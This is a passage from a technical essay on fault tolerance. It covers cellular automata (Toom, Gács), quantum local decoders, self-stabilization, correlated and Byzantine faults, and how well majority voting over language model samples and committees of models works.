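*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives a short proof that this works. A cell can be wrong without a fault of its own only if, one step earlier, at least two of the three cells in some vote were wrong. Tracing these errors back until each branch ends at a fault produces a tree. Because Toom's rule shrinks islands, errors can't persist without new faults, and a tree with n faults has at most 4(n − 1) links. This limits the number of possible trees to 48 × 1,152^(4(n−1)), and each one occurs with probability at most ε^n. When ε is below 2.8 × 10^-13, adding up these probabilities shows that a cell is wrong at most 96ε of the time. Like Fowler's proof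 for the surface code, this one counts many combinations that could never cause an error, so the bound is far too pessimistic.

The design has two practical problems. All the cells have to update at the same moment, which is unrealistic for a very large machine. The machine would also overheat, because correcting an error destroys information and so releases heat. Gacs explains that every cell in a solid block would need its own energy supply and its own route for removing heat. A flat machine avoids this because the third dimension is available for cooling.

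### The positive rates conjecture

Toom's rule has no counterpart on a line, because no monotone two-state rule can remove islands of both 0s and 1s there. Gray (1982), in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems on ℤ*, proved that one large class of one-dimensional systems always eventually loses all information about its starting state. In these systems, each cell has two states, interacts only with its nearest neighbours, and tends either to match them or to differ from them. Such results supported the positive rates conjecture, which held that every one-dimensional automaton loses this information if faults can put any cell into any state.

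Several attempts came close to a counterexample. In 1978, Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin published a simple two-state rule that removes every island when there are no faults, but strongly biased noise makes it lose the stored bit. Boris Tsirelson designed a line of cells that preserves a bit, but its cells follow different rules at different places and times, according to a plan that faults can't affect.

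Gács disproved the conjecture in 1986 with a uniform automaton based on Kurdyumov's ideas. Since local votes can't remove long islands, the cells have to carry information over long distances, and they must be organized to do so reliably. In a uniform automaton, this organization exists only in the cells' states, where faults can damage it like any other data.

### Automata inside automata

Gács's *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* begins with a simplified version of the design, in which a group of neighbouring cells, called a colony, simulates a single cell of a second automaton. Each member stores its address within the colony and a counter that tracks the colony's progress through its current work period. Together, the members store three copies of the simulated cell's state.

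During a work period, the colony takes a majority vote among the three copies, fetches the states of the two neighbouring colonies and computes its simulated cell's next state. It stores the result as the first of three new copies. The colony then repeats the whole procedure for the second copy and again for the third, and replaces the old copies with the new ones. A single fault can spoil at most one copy, and the next vote corrects it.

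A simulated cell therefore fails only if at least two faults occur close together. With Q cells per colony and U steps per work period, there are QU opportunities for a fault, so the failure rate is of order (QUε)². If Q were 100 and U were 1,000, a simulated cell would be more reliable than a real one when ε was below about one in 10 billion. The second automaton's cells can form colonies that simulate a third automaton, and so on. As with nested quantum codes, the number of levels needed grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's length.

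Voting can repair a colony's data but not its organization. If a fault changes a cell's address, the neighbours' addresses reveal the mistake. Cells that conflict with their neighbours become vacant, and neighbouring cells later fill the gap. Gács prevents faults from corrupting the colony's program by building the program into the rule that every cell follows, instead of storing it in the cells.

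The hardest damage to repair looks normal from nearby. For example, a burst of faults could erase two neighbouring colonies and put one complete colony in the middle of the gap. Every cell in the new colony is consistent with its neighbours, and the cells at the boundaries don't have enough information to identify which colony is misplaced. Gács compares such structures to viruses and cancer. His solution allows misplaced colonies and gives the simulated automaton, which is the next level up, rules for removing them.

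Each cell in the full design has a very large number of states, and the version Gács published in 2001, which also allows cells to update at different times, takes more than 150 pages to describe. Gray, who refereed that paper, wrote a reader's guide to it for the same journal, based on a simpler version of the automaton. Even storing a single bit seems to require almost all the organization needed for general computation, and in 2023 Gács still described finding a simpler example as an open challenge.

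In two dimensions, Toom's rule makes the organization much easier to maintain. Gács's 1989 design uses the rule to protect the structure of the colonies and a hierarchy with error-correcting codes to protect the data. The design needs only a constant number of cells for each cell of the original computation, so it achieves the positive capacity for noisy computation that Elias had asked about. But it slows the computation by a factor that grows slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of the computation's size.

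### Local decoders for quantum memories

Quantum researchers have returned to these ideas because a central decoder has to collect and process data from the whole machine as fast as the data arrives. A local decoder places a small processor at each check, and each processor communicates only with its neighbours. *Local decoder for the toric code via signal exchange* (2026) explains that the direct quantum version of Toom's rule needs a four-dimensional code. In two-dimensional codes such as the toric code, nothing near one end of a chain of errors shows where the other end is. Local decoders for these codes therefore face much the same difficulty as a one-dimensional classical memory.

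Gács's approach solves this problem too. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) uses hierarchies like those of Tsirelson and Gács to preserve an encoded qubit for a time exponential in the size of the code. All its operations are local and noisy, but they vary in space and time, as Tsirelson's do. *Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (2026) proves a threshold theorem for a quantum cellular automaton that corrects its own errors. The automaton simulates itself and uses Toom's rule to repair the structure, much as Gács's two-dimensional classical design does.

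Simpler decoders need less machinery but usually have weaker guarantees. *High-performance cellular automaton decoders for quantum repetition and toric code* (Winter and Guedes, 2026) presents a non-hierarchical decoder that tolerates error rates up to about 7.4% if the checks are always read correctly. When checks can be misread, the paper's simulations suggest that the decoder has no threshold, although it still suppresses errors strongly at the code sizes simulated. Such a decoder could be useful in a machine of limited size, but without a threshold, adding qubits would not make the machine arbitrarily reliable.

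Many local decoders also assume that the classical processors never fail. According to *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes* (2026), one local decoder with a proven threshold needs error-free classical bits, and the number per qubit grows as a power of the logarithm of the code's width. Such decoders therefore rely on some of the protected equipment that Gács's automata were designed to avoid.

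Computation is harder to protect than storage. *Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes* (2026) presents local decoders that support computation. It reports that the only earlier designs that did this at any scale in low dimensions used nested codes or Gács's method of self-simulation.

No general procedure can determine which designs work. Kurdyumov proved that no algorithm can decide, for every noisy classical automaton, whether it loses all information about its starting state. *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026) proves a quantum counterpart: no algorithm can determine from the noise rate whether a fixed circuit preserves stored information. Toom's geometric criterion works only because it is limited to monotone rules with two states.

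### Recovery from any state

A threshold theorem allows faults to continue forever, provided they are rare enough. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra defined a different guarantee in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974). He called a system self-stabilizing if it always reaches a legitimate state in a finite number of moves and then stays in legitimate states, whatever state it starts in and whatever order its machines act in. The starting state can result from any damage, including a change to every machine's memory at once.

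Dijkstra's main example is a ring of machines that take turns, for instance to use a shared printer. A machine may act only when it holds a privilege, now usually called a token, and a state is legitimate if exactly one machine holds a token. There is no central record of whose turn it is, and each machine sees only its own state and its neighbours' states.

The machines are numbered from 0 to N, and each stores a value from 0 to K − 1, where K is larger than N. Machine 0 has a token when its value equals that of machine N, the last in the ring. When machine 0 acts, it adds 1 to its value, going back to 0 after K − 1. Every other machine has a token when its value differs from that of the machine before it, and when it acts, it copies that machine's value.

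The table shows a ring of four machines with K = 4. Damage has left each machine with a token, and at each move a scheduler picks one machine that has a token to act.

| Move | Numbers in machines 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Machines with a token |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 3, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 |
| Machine 2 copies | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 0, 1 and 3 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 2, 3, 3, 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
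| Machine 1 copies | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

After three moves, only one token is left, and it then travels around the ring. At least one token always remains, because if machines 1 to N have none, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 has one. The number of tokens never increases, because a machine that acts loses its token and can pass one only to the next machine.

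The ring always gets down to one token because only machine 0 creates new numbers. Machines 1 to N hold at most N different numbers, so at least one of the K possible numbers is missing among them. Machine 0 eventually reaches a missing number. It can't act again until machine N holds the same number, which requires every machine in between to have copied it. All the numbers are then equal, and only machine 0 has a token. Hoepman (1999), in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N*, showed that one number fewer is enough in rings of three or more machines, so the ring in the table would also work with K = 3.

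Machine 0 has to follow a different rule from the other machines. In a 1973 manuscript, Dijkstra explained that a ring of identical machines can fail if the number of machines is not prime, because a symmetrical starting state can stay symmetrical forever. For example, in a ring of four identical machines, opposite machines might start with the same number. If the scheduler always picks opposite machines one after the other, they keep making the same changes, and the ring never settles on a single token. Toom's rule works with identical cells because they have to agree on a value, whereas the ring has to single out one machine.

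### What self-stabilization cannot restore

The ring's guarantee applies only after faults stop. If each machine in a ring of 1,000 had a 1% chance of a fault during every move, about ten machines would change their numbers at random per move, and the ring would almost never have just one token. The simulations suggest that a large grid following Toom's rule can keep its bit when a similar share of its cells has faults at every step. But if a single burst of faults changes most of the grid from 0 to 1, Toom's rule removes the remaining 0s and preserves the wrong value.

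No memory can recover from every possible state. To store a bit, a system needs separate legitimate states for 0 and 1, and damage can turn one into the other without leaving a sign of a fault. A self-stabilizing system restores legitimate behaviour, but not lost data. In the example, we can't tell from the ring's final states which numbers the machines held before the damage or which machine had the turn.

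Gács's hierarchical automata therefore combine both kinds of protection. After a large burst of faults, fragments of broken colonies remove themselves and neighbouring colonies rebuild the structure, whatever state the burst left behind. The new colonies then recover the lost data from redundant copies at higher levels, if enough of those copies survived.

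## Faults that are correlated or malicious

A redundant system can rebuild lost data only if enough copies survive, and a shared cause can damage all of them at once. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation between them can cancel most of the benefit of voting. Threshold theorems still hold for correlated noise if large groups of simultaneous faults are exponentially rare. A faulty part can also send different values to different receivers. Unless messages are signed, agreement then requires more than two thirds of the parts to work correctly.

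### What correlated votes are worth

Suppose N copies vote, each is wrong with probability ε, and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. Count 1 for each wrong copy and 0 for each right one. Each count has variance ε(1 − ε), and each pair has covariance ρε(1 − ε). The variance of the total contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so the fraction of wrong copies has variance

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

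For M independent copies, the variance would be ε(1 − ε)/M. The two are equal when

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

M is the effective number of votes. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.1, even a million copies are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

The formula describes how much the fraction of wrong copies varies, not how often the majority is wrong. The table compares two groups of copies, both with an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.1. In the first group, a common cause makes every copy wrong 1.1% of the time. In the remaining cases, each copy errs independently with a probability of 9%. In the second group, one task in eleven is hard, and each copy errs independently on 40% of the hard tasks and 7% of the others.

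| Copies | Effective number of votes | Majority error, common cause | Majority error, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 11 | 5.5 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 101 | 9.2 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,001 | 9.9 | 1.1% | Less than one in a billion |

Each copy in the second group is more likely to be right than wrong even on hard tasks, so enough votes remove almost all the errors. In the first group, extra copies soon stop helping. If all the copies are wrong together with probability c, and otherwise err independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

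c + (1 − c) × (majority error of N independent copies with error rate p).

The second term vanishes as N grows if p is below ½, but c remains.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a smoother model for groups of language models and find a floor on the error rate. Each voter has a score that combines a shared random factor with a private one, and the voter errs when its score falls below a cut-off. With unlimited voters, even the best way of combining their answers is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is each voter's error rate and r is the correlation between scores. This is the probability that the shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. The error rate and correlation in the table correspond to an r of about 0.24, which gives a floor of about 0.5%.

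Faults with a common cause also limit how long a computation can stay reliable. If an undetected event has probability c per step of flipping every copy of a bit at once, the memory behaves like von Neumann's single relay, and its correlation with the original bit is at most (1 − 2c)^L after L steps. With c at 0.1%, the memory is right only 57% of the time after 1,000 steps. Better components don't help unless they also reduce c. The error bursts that set the floor on the error rate in Google's repetition code are an example of this problem.

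### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Copies of a program share all its mistakes. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate programmers write N programs from one specification and taking a vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

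Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

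Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, compared with less than one expected. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, so rounding gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one possible arrangement.

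The average correlation between two programs' failures, calculated from the published counts, was only about 0.018. By the formula above, the 27 programs were still worth about 18 independent votes. However, two copies fail together with probability ε² + ρε(1 − ε), and the second term dominates once ρ is larger than ε. Here ρ was about 25 times ε. A vote among three programs made failures nearly 20 times rarer on average, compared with more than 600 times if failures had been independent.

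Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment was small, that its student programmers had not followed a strict development process, and that 200 tests were too few. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment, and that the students had already tested their programs themselves. The programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments with available failure rates. Knight and Leveson also argued that counting identical faults misses the point, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can cause failures on the same input. The six-program experiment had not tested whether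 failures were independent, and its 64-page specification left less room for diversity by prescribing many of the algorithms. According to Knight and Leveson, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs, also rejected independence.

The critics might be right that a stricter process would reduce coincident failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for one small application, and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

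The assumption of independence is hardest to test in the systems where it matters most. Aviation regulators require critical systems to fail less often than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The question has become practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

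### Correlations that threshold theorems survive

Many threshold proofs require only locally stochastic noise, not independent faults. Under locally stochastic noise, the probability that r specified components all fail is at most ε^r. Von Neumann's more realistic noise model meets this condition because a component's chance of a fault never exceeds ε.

The condition works because it carries over from one level of encoding to the next. Suppose a module fails only if both locations in one of A harmful pairs are faulty. For r specified modules to fail together, faults must occur at 2r locations, and there are at most A^r ways to choose the pairs. If the modules share no locations, the probability is at most

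A^r × ε^(2r) = (Aε²)^r.

The modules therefore satisfy the same condition as the components, with Aε² in place of ε.

A common cause that hits every component with probability c breaks the condition, however small c is, because c is larger than ε^r once r is large enough. An event that hits a limited number of components can also require too high an ε. If it hits 30 specified components with probability 3 × 10^-10, roughly the size and frequency of Google's bursts, ε must be at least 48%, far above any known quantum threshold.

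Quantum noise is harder to describe in this way, because qubits interact continuously with an environment that may retain the effects of earlier interactions. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate* already covered correlations that decay exponentially. In 2005, Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill's *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise* proved a threshold theorem for unwanted interactions between every pair of qubits, however far apart.

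Their theorem assumes a limit on the total strength of each qubit's interactions with all the others during one gate. In D dimensions, the number of qubits at distance r grows as r^(D−1), so this total stays finite however large the machine gets if the interactions weaken faster than 1/r^D. On a flat chip, they must weaken faster than the inverse square of the distance.

The proof divides each gate into very short intervals and tracks the first unwanted interaction that affects each specified qubit. One interaction can damage two qubits, so as few as r/2 interactions can cause r faults. If η is the limit on a qubit's total interaction strength, the noise satisfies an ε^r bound on amplitudes, not probabilities, with ε about 4.6√η.

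The proven threshold for η is only about 10^-10. Aharonov and colleagues call this discouraging but probably much too pessimistic, because the proof assumes that the amplitudes of all harmful sequences of faults reinforce one another.

### Kalai's objection to quantum computers

Kalai argues that entangled qubits inevitably suffer joint errors too often for any threshold theorem to apply. The current form of his conjecture concerns noise that replaces the state of two qubits with a completely random one. Let t be the rate at which an ordinary two-qubit gate causes such an error.

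A computer can entangle qubits 1 and 3 without a direct gate between them by applying one gate to qubits 1 and 2 and another to qubits 2 and 3, then measuring qubit 2. In the standard model, if each gate fails with probability t, this procedure fully randomizes qubits 1 and 3 only when both gates fail, which has probability t². If t is 0.5%, t² is 0.0025%. Kalai conjectures that the true rate stays close to t, however the computer creates the entanglement. He extends this conjecture to any two qubits that could become entangled by measuring the others, which probably includes many of the pairs in an error-correcting code.

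*The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* shows why this would be so damaging. Suppose noise hits each qubit with probability 2t/3 and both qubits in any given pair with probability t/3. Among n qubits, the average number of affected qubits then grows in proportion to n, while the average number of affected pairs grows in proportion to n². This is possible only if the errors arrive in large groups. Kalai proves that, for large n, noise hits at least a quarter of the qubits at once with probability at least 2t/9, or 0.11% when t is 0.5%. Such bursts would act as a common cause of errors, and a larger code would not prevent them.

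Kalai says he reached the conjecture by looking for a law of noise that would defeat error correction. He does not propose a single physical mechanism. The physicist Aram Harrow debated him in 2012 and asked, in *Flying machines of the 21st century* (Harrow, 2012), why such errors don't also defeat classical computers, whose parts are quantum too. Kalai replies that his conjecture does not apply to classical computers, and that noisy quantum systems can still support simple classical error correction.

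Another objection is that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that the physical process that creates entanglement also produces the correlated noise. He accepts the theorems about long-range noise but points out that many weak interactions are different from a substantial joint error on every pair of qubits.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that experiments are evidence against Kalai's view, because the accuracy of large circuits falls as the product of their gates' accuracies, as it would with independent errors. In *Scott Aaronson’s View of my View About Quantum Computing*, Kalai (2026) answers that he never predicted otherwise. He is right that this evidence does not settle the matter, because such measurements mainly estimate how often no error occurs and don't show whether errors come in groups when they do occur.

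Error-correction experiments are a more direct test, because a code fails when too many errors occur together. Kalai (2026) concedes in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Physical Cat States* that surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 appear "at least superficially" to conflict with the conjecture. In *Why noise may doom quantum computers*, an interview with Boger (2026), he said the results were not yet strong enough to refute it.

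Quantinuum's later result is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. If t were 0.1%, close to the error rate of unencoded gates on that processor, Kalai's theorem would predict about 130 large bursts in the 580,000 cycles of the distance-7 test. Each would affect at least a quarter of the data qubits, far more than the three errors the code can always correct. Only three runs failed. This comparison assumes that the conjecture applies to each cycle separately and that t is 0.1%. Kalai has not specified either for this machine.

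Kalai proposes a cleaner test that needs only three or four qubits. Experimenters would build the same gate directly and indirectly, apply both versions to 16 simple input states, and work out from the outputs how often each version randomizes both qubits. A rate near t for the indirect gate would support him, and a rate near t² would count against him. He agrees with critics that few laboratories are likely to run the experiment for this purpose.

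Kalai's second argument assumes only ordinary noise. He argues that small noisy quantum machines cannot outperform classical computers, and that efforts to reduce gate errors will stall before they reach the level needed for error correction. He accepts that Google's 2019 claim to have outperformed classical computers would refute this argument if it stands, but he and his collaborators dispute the experiment's analysis. Aaronson counters that about a dozen other experiments have reached the same conclusion. A twelvefold reduction in logical errors with each increase in code size is also hard to reconcile with the barrier Kalai predicts.

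### The Byzantine generals problem

Deliberate faults can be worse than correlated ones, because a malicious part can behave in the most damaging way and send conflicting messages to different parts. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this as the Byzantine generals problem. A commander orders several lieutenants to attack or retreat, and some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all choose the same action. If the commander is loyal, they must also follow the order. Each receiver knows who sent a message but can't prove to anyone else what it said.

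A failing circuit can have the same effect as a malicious component. If it produces a voltage between the levels for 0 and 1, one computer may read it as 0 and another as 1. Ordinary voting then fails to produce agreement if the computers vote on different values.

Three parties cannot solve the problem if one may be a traitor. The proof compares three situations involving a commander and two lieutenants, A and B, who tell each other which order they received.

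| Traitor | Commander tells A | B tells A | Commander tells B | A tells B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Attack | "Retreat" | Attack | "Attack" |
| A | Retreat | "Retreat" | Retreat | "Attack" |
| Commander | Attack | "Retreat" | Retreat | "Attack" |

When B is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered an attack, so A must attack despite B's false report. When A is the traitor, the loyal commander has ordered a retreat, so B must retreat despite A's false report. When the commander is the traitor, each lieutenant receives exactly the same messages as when the other lieutenant was the traitor. A therefore attacks and B retreats, even though both are loyal.

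Further rounds of messages don't help, because a traitor can simulate the other parties and keep each false story consistent for as long as the exchange continues.

No method can guarantee agreement among 3f parties with f traitors either. If one could, three generals could each play the parts of f parties and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. Tolerating f traitors therefore requires at least 3f + 1 parties.

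Four parties, a commander and three lieutenants, are enough to reach agreement despite one traitor. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values received. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant receives the correct order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and these two values outvote the traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same decision. For more traitors, the lieutenants repeat this procedure for the reports themselves. With f traitors, the original method takes f + 1 rounds, and the number of messages grows very quickly with f.

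Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement. In the three-party case, A and B could show each other their signed orders. If the orders conflicted, both would know that the commander was the traitor and could choose the same default action.

### Limits on the number of faults and on their probability

The 3f + 1 rule limits how many parts may be faulty but assumes nothing about how often faults occur or how they are related. It guarantees agreement when up to f parts are faulty, even if they all cooperate against the rest, but not when f + 1 are faulty.

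A threshold theorem instead limits the probability of a fault in each part. The number of faults can therefore grow with the machine, but they must not concentrate in the same place too often. A computer divided into 1,000 triplicated sections can survive hundreds of faults if each is in a different section, but anyone who can choose where faults occur can defeat it with two well-chosen faults in one section. Anshu and colleagues' joint encoding removes this weakness for classical circuits.

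If faults are independent and each party is unlikely to be faulty, the number of faulty parties will almost always stay below a predictable limit. With four parties and a 1% chance that each is faulty, more than one is faulty about 0.06% of the time. With 31 parties, the chance that more than ten are faulty is about 7 × 10^-15. But if all 31 run the same flawed program, a single input can make them all faulty, so the chance that more than ten are faulty is at least the probability of that input.

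## Voting among language model samples and agents

Repeated calls to one language model are like copies of one program, except that the model chooses its words partly at random. It may answer the same question correctly on one call and wrongly on the next, and voting can remove such errors. In November 2025, researchers reported that voting had kept a small model free of errors through more than a million steps of a puzzle. They had given the model the strategy for solving it. Voting usually helps less on harder questions, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and different models tend to share them.

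### Self-consistency and its threshold

The standard method, self-consistency, samples several answers from one model, each with its reasoning written out, then compares only the final answers and keeps the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They expected correct reasoning to lead to the same answer more often than mistaken reasoning does. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers from a fixed set, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so that software can tell which ones match.

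If a question has only two possible answers, voting helps when the component error rate, ε, is below ½. With more possible answers, the right one only has to be more likely than any single wrong one, as in Tan and colleagues' gates with many symbols. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), eight of a model's 20 responses to a question are right. A vote among nine responses drawn from this pool is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong ones all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ.

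The condition applies to each question separately. Suppose a test has only two-option questions, and a model gets half of them right 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. One sample per question scores 50% on average. A vote among unlimited samples also scores 50%, because it is always right on the easier half and always wrong on the harder half. In general, as samples are added, the vote's score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick found in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) that the vote settles within a few dozen samples, and that further samples only make its outcome more certain, whether right or wrong.

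Voting can lower accuracy on most questions even when it raises the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting among 64 samples instead of using one raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. But it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Large gains on a minority of questions outweighed these losses. Bahuguna also tried to predict which questions would benefit from voting, using either the agreement among a few samples or the model's confidence in its words, but neither method did noticeably better than voting on every question.

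Better reasoning leaves fewer questions below the threshold, but it can make the remaining errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected about 75,000 samples from the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The harm to voting was smaller than this suggests, because the number of questions that a vote could decide also fell by a factor of 2.7 with reasoning on. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test, once Althoubi had corrected for the number of comparisons.

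### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to guard against errors at every step of a long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Earlier in 2025, models that wrote out the whole solution on their own had made mistakes within a few hundred moves.

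MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting positions. Ordinary software keeps requesting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning positions to the next step. It discards replies that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). With k set to 3 and gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

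The chance of success follows from a symmetry. Let p = 1 − ε be the probability that a reply is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong votes throughout gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original sequence has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^k. The right answer therefore wins with probability

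p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If ε is 1 in 1,000, a lead of k votes gives odds of 999^k to 1 in favour of the right answer. With k = 2, about one step in a million fails, so the whole run has 1.05 expected failures and a 35% chance of finishing without one. With k = 3, about one step in a billion fails, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Each extra vote in the lead makes failures 999 times rarer, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger.

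For a task of s steps, k must grow in proportion to ln s. Each reply adds an average of 1 − 2ε votes to the right answer's lead over its rival, so a step takes about k/(1 − 2ε) replies. The total number of replies is therefore proportional to s ln s, the same form as the number of components needed for multiplexing. The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Error rate per call | Lead needed for a 90% chance of a perfect run | Average replies per step |
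|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |
| 40% | 40 | 200 |
| 49% | 403 | About 20,000 |

MAKER's threshold is 50%, three times the limit for von Neumann's three-input majority gates, because MAKER counts its votes with conventional software, whose error rate is negligible by comparison.

Small steps matter because a reply counts as right only if every move in it is right. If each call covered m moves, the cost would grow in proportion to p^(−m), where p is the chance of getting a single move right.

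The formula also assumes that errors on the same step are independent, which was nearly true. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step was wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. When the researchers accepted long replies as votes and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding both kinds of reply removed many of these shared errors.

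### What made the puzzle suitable

The researchers gave the model a strategy, so it only had to follow instructions. Each step had a single right answer, which the model found almost every time, and software could check whether two replies matched exactly. If the strategy had been wrong, nearly all the votes would have gone to the wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues present the experiment as a test of execution and leave planning to later work. In a preliminary extension to multiplying large numbers, agents also propose and vote on ways to divide the problem. The researchers call the results promising.

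There is little evidence from less tidy tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Lyzr that processes financial documents, routes customer requests and analyzes contracts. The system splits the work into small actions, runs five to 13 model calls on each, groups the answers by similarity of meaning and chooses the largest group. The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions. Its theory assumes that calls err independently, but if all the models misread one action in 100,000 in the same way, that alone would cause ten errors per million. Grouping answers by meaning is also less reliable than exact matching, so the error correction can itself fail.

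### Errors that voters share

Voting removes only the errors that vary from one sample to the next. A model's samples can be independent on any one question. But if the model is nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others, the samples' errors are strongly correlated across the whole test, and extra samples add little. MAKER succeeded because almost all of its steps had a similar, low error rate.

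Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this correlation in 28 models. Each model voted four times on whether to accept or reject each of 1,557 items, which were factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Li and Hai used the same kind of statistical model as Turkmen and colleagues, in which each voter has a score that is partly shared with the others. The median correlation between scores was 1.00 for repeated votes by one model, and a vote among three samples from the same model removed almost no errors. For openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. At that level, if each model is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote is still wrong about 14% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters.

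Averaging numerical estimates has the same weakness. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated roughly. About 91% of the variance in the errors came from error common to all of a model's answers to a question. Every model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the errors on each question had been independent and centred on zero. By the effective-votes formula, 30 answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so stronger models may gain more from averaging.

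### Committees of different models

Using different models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

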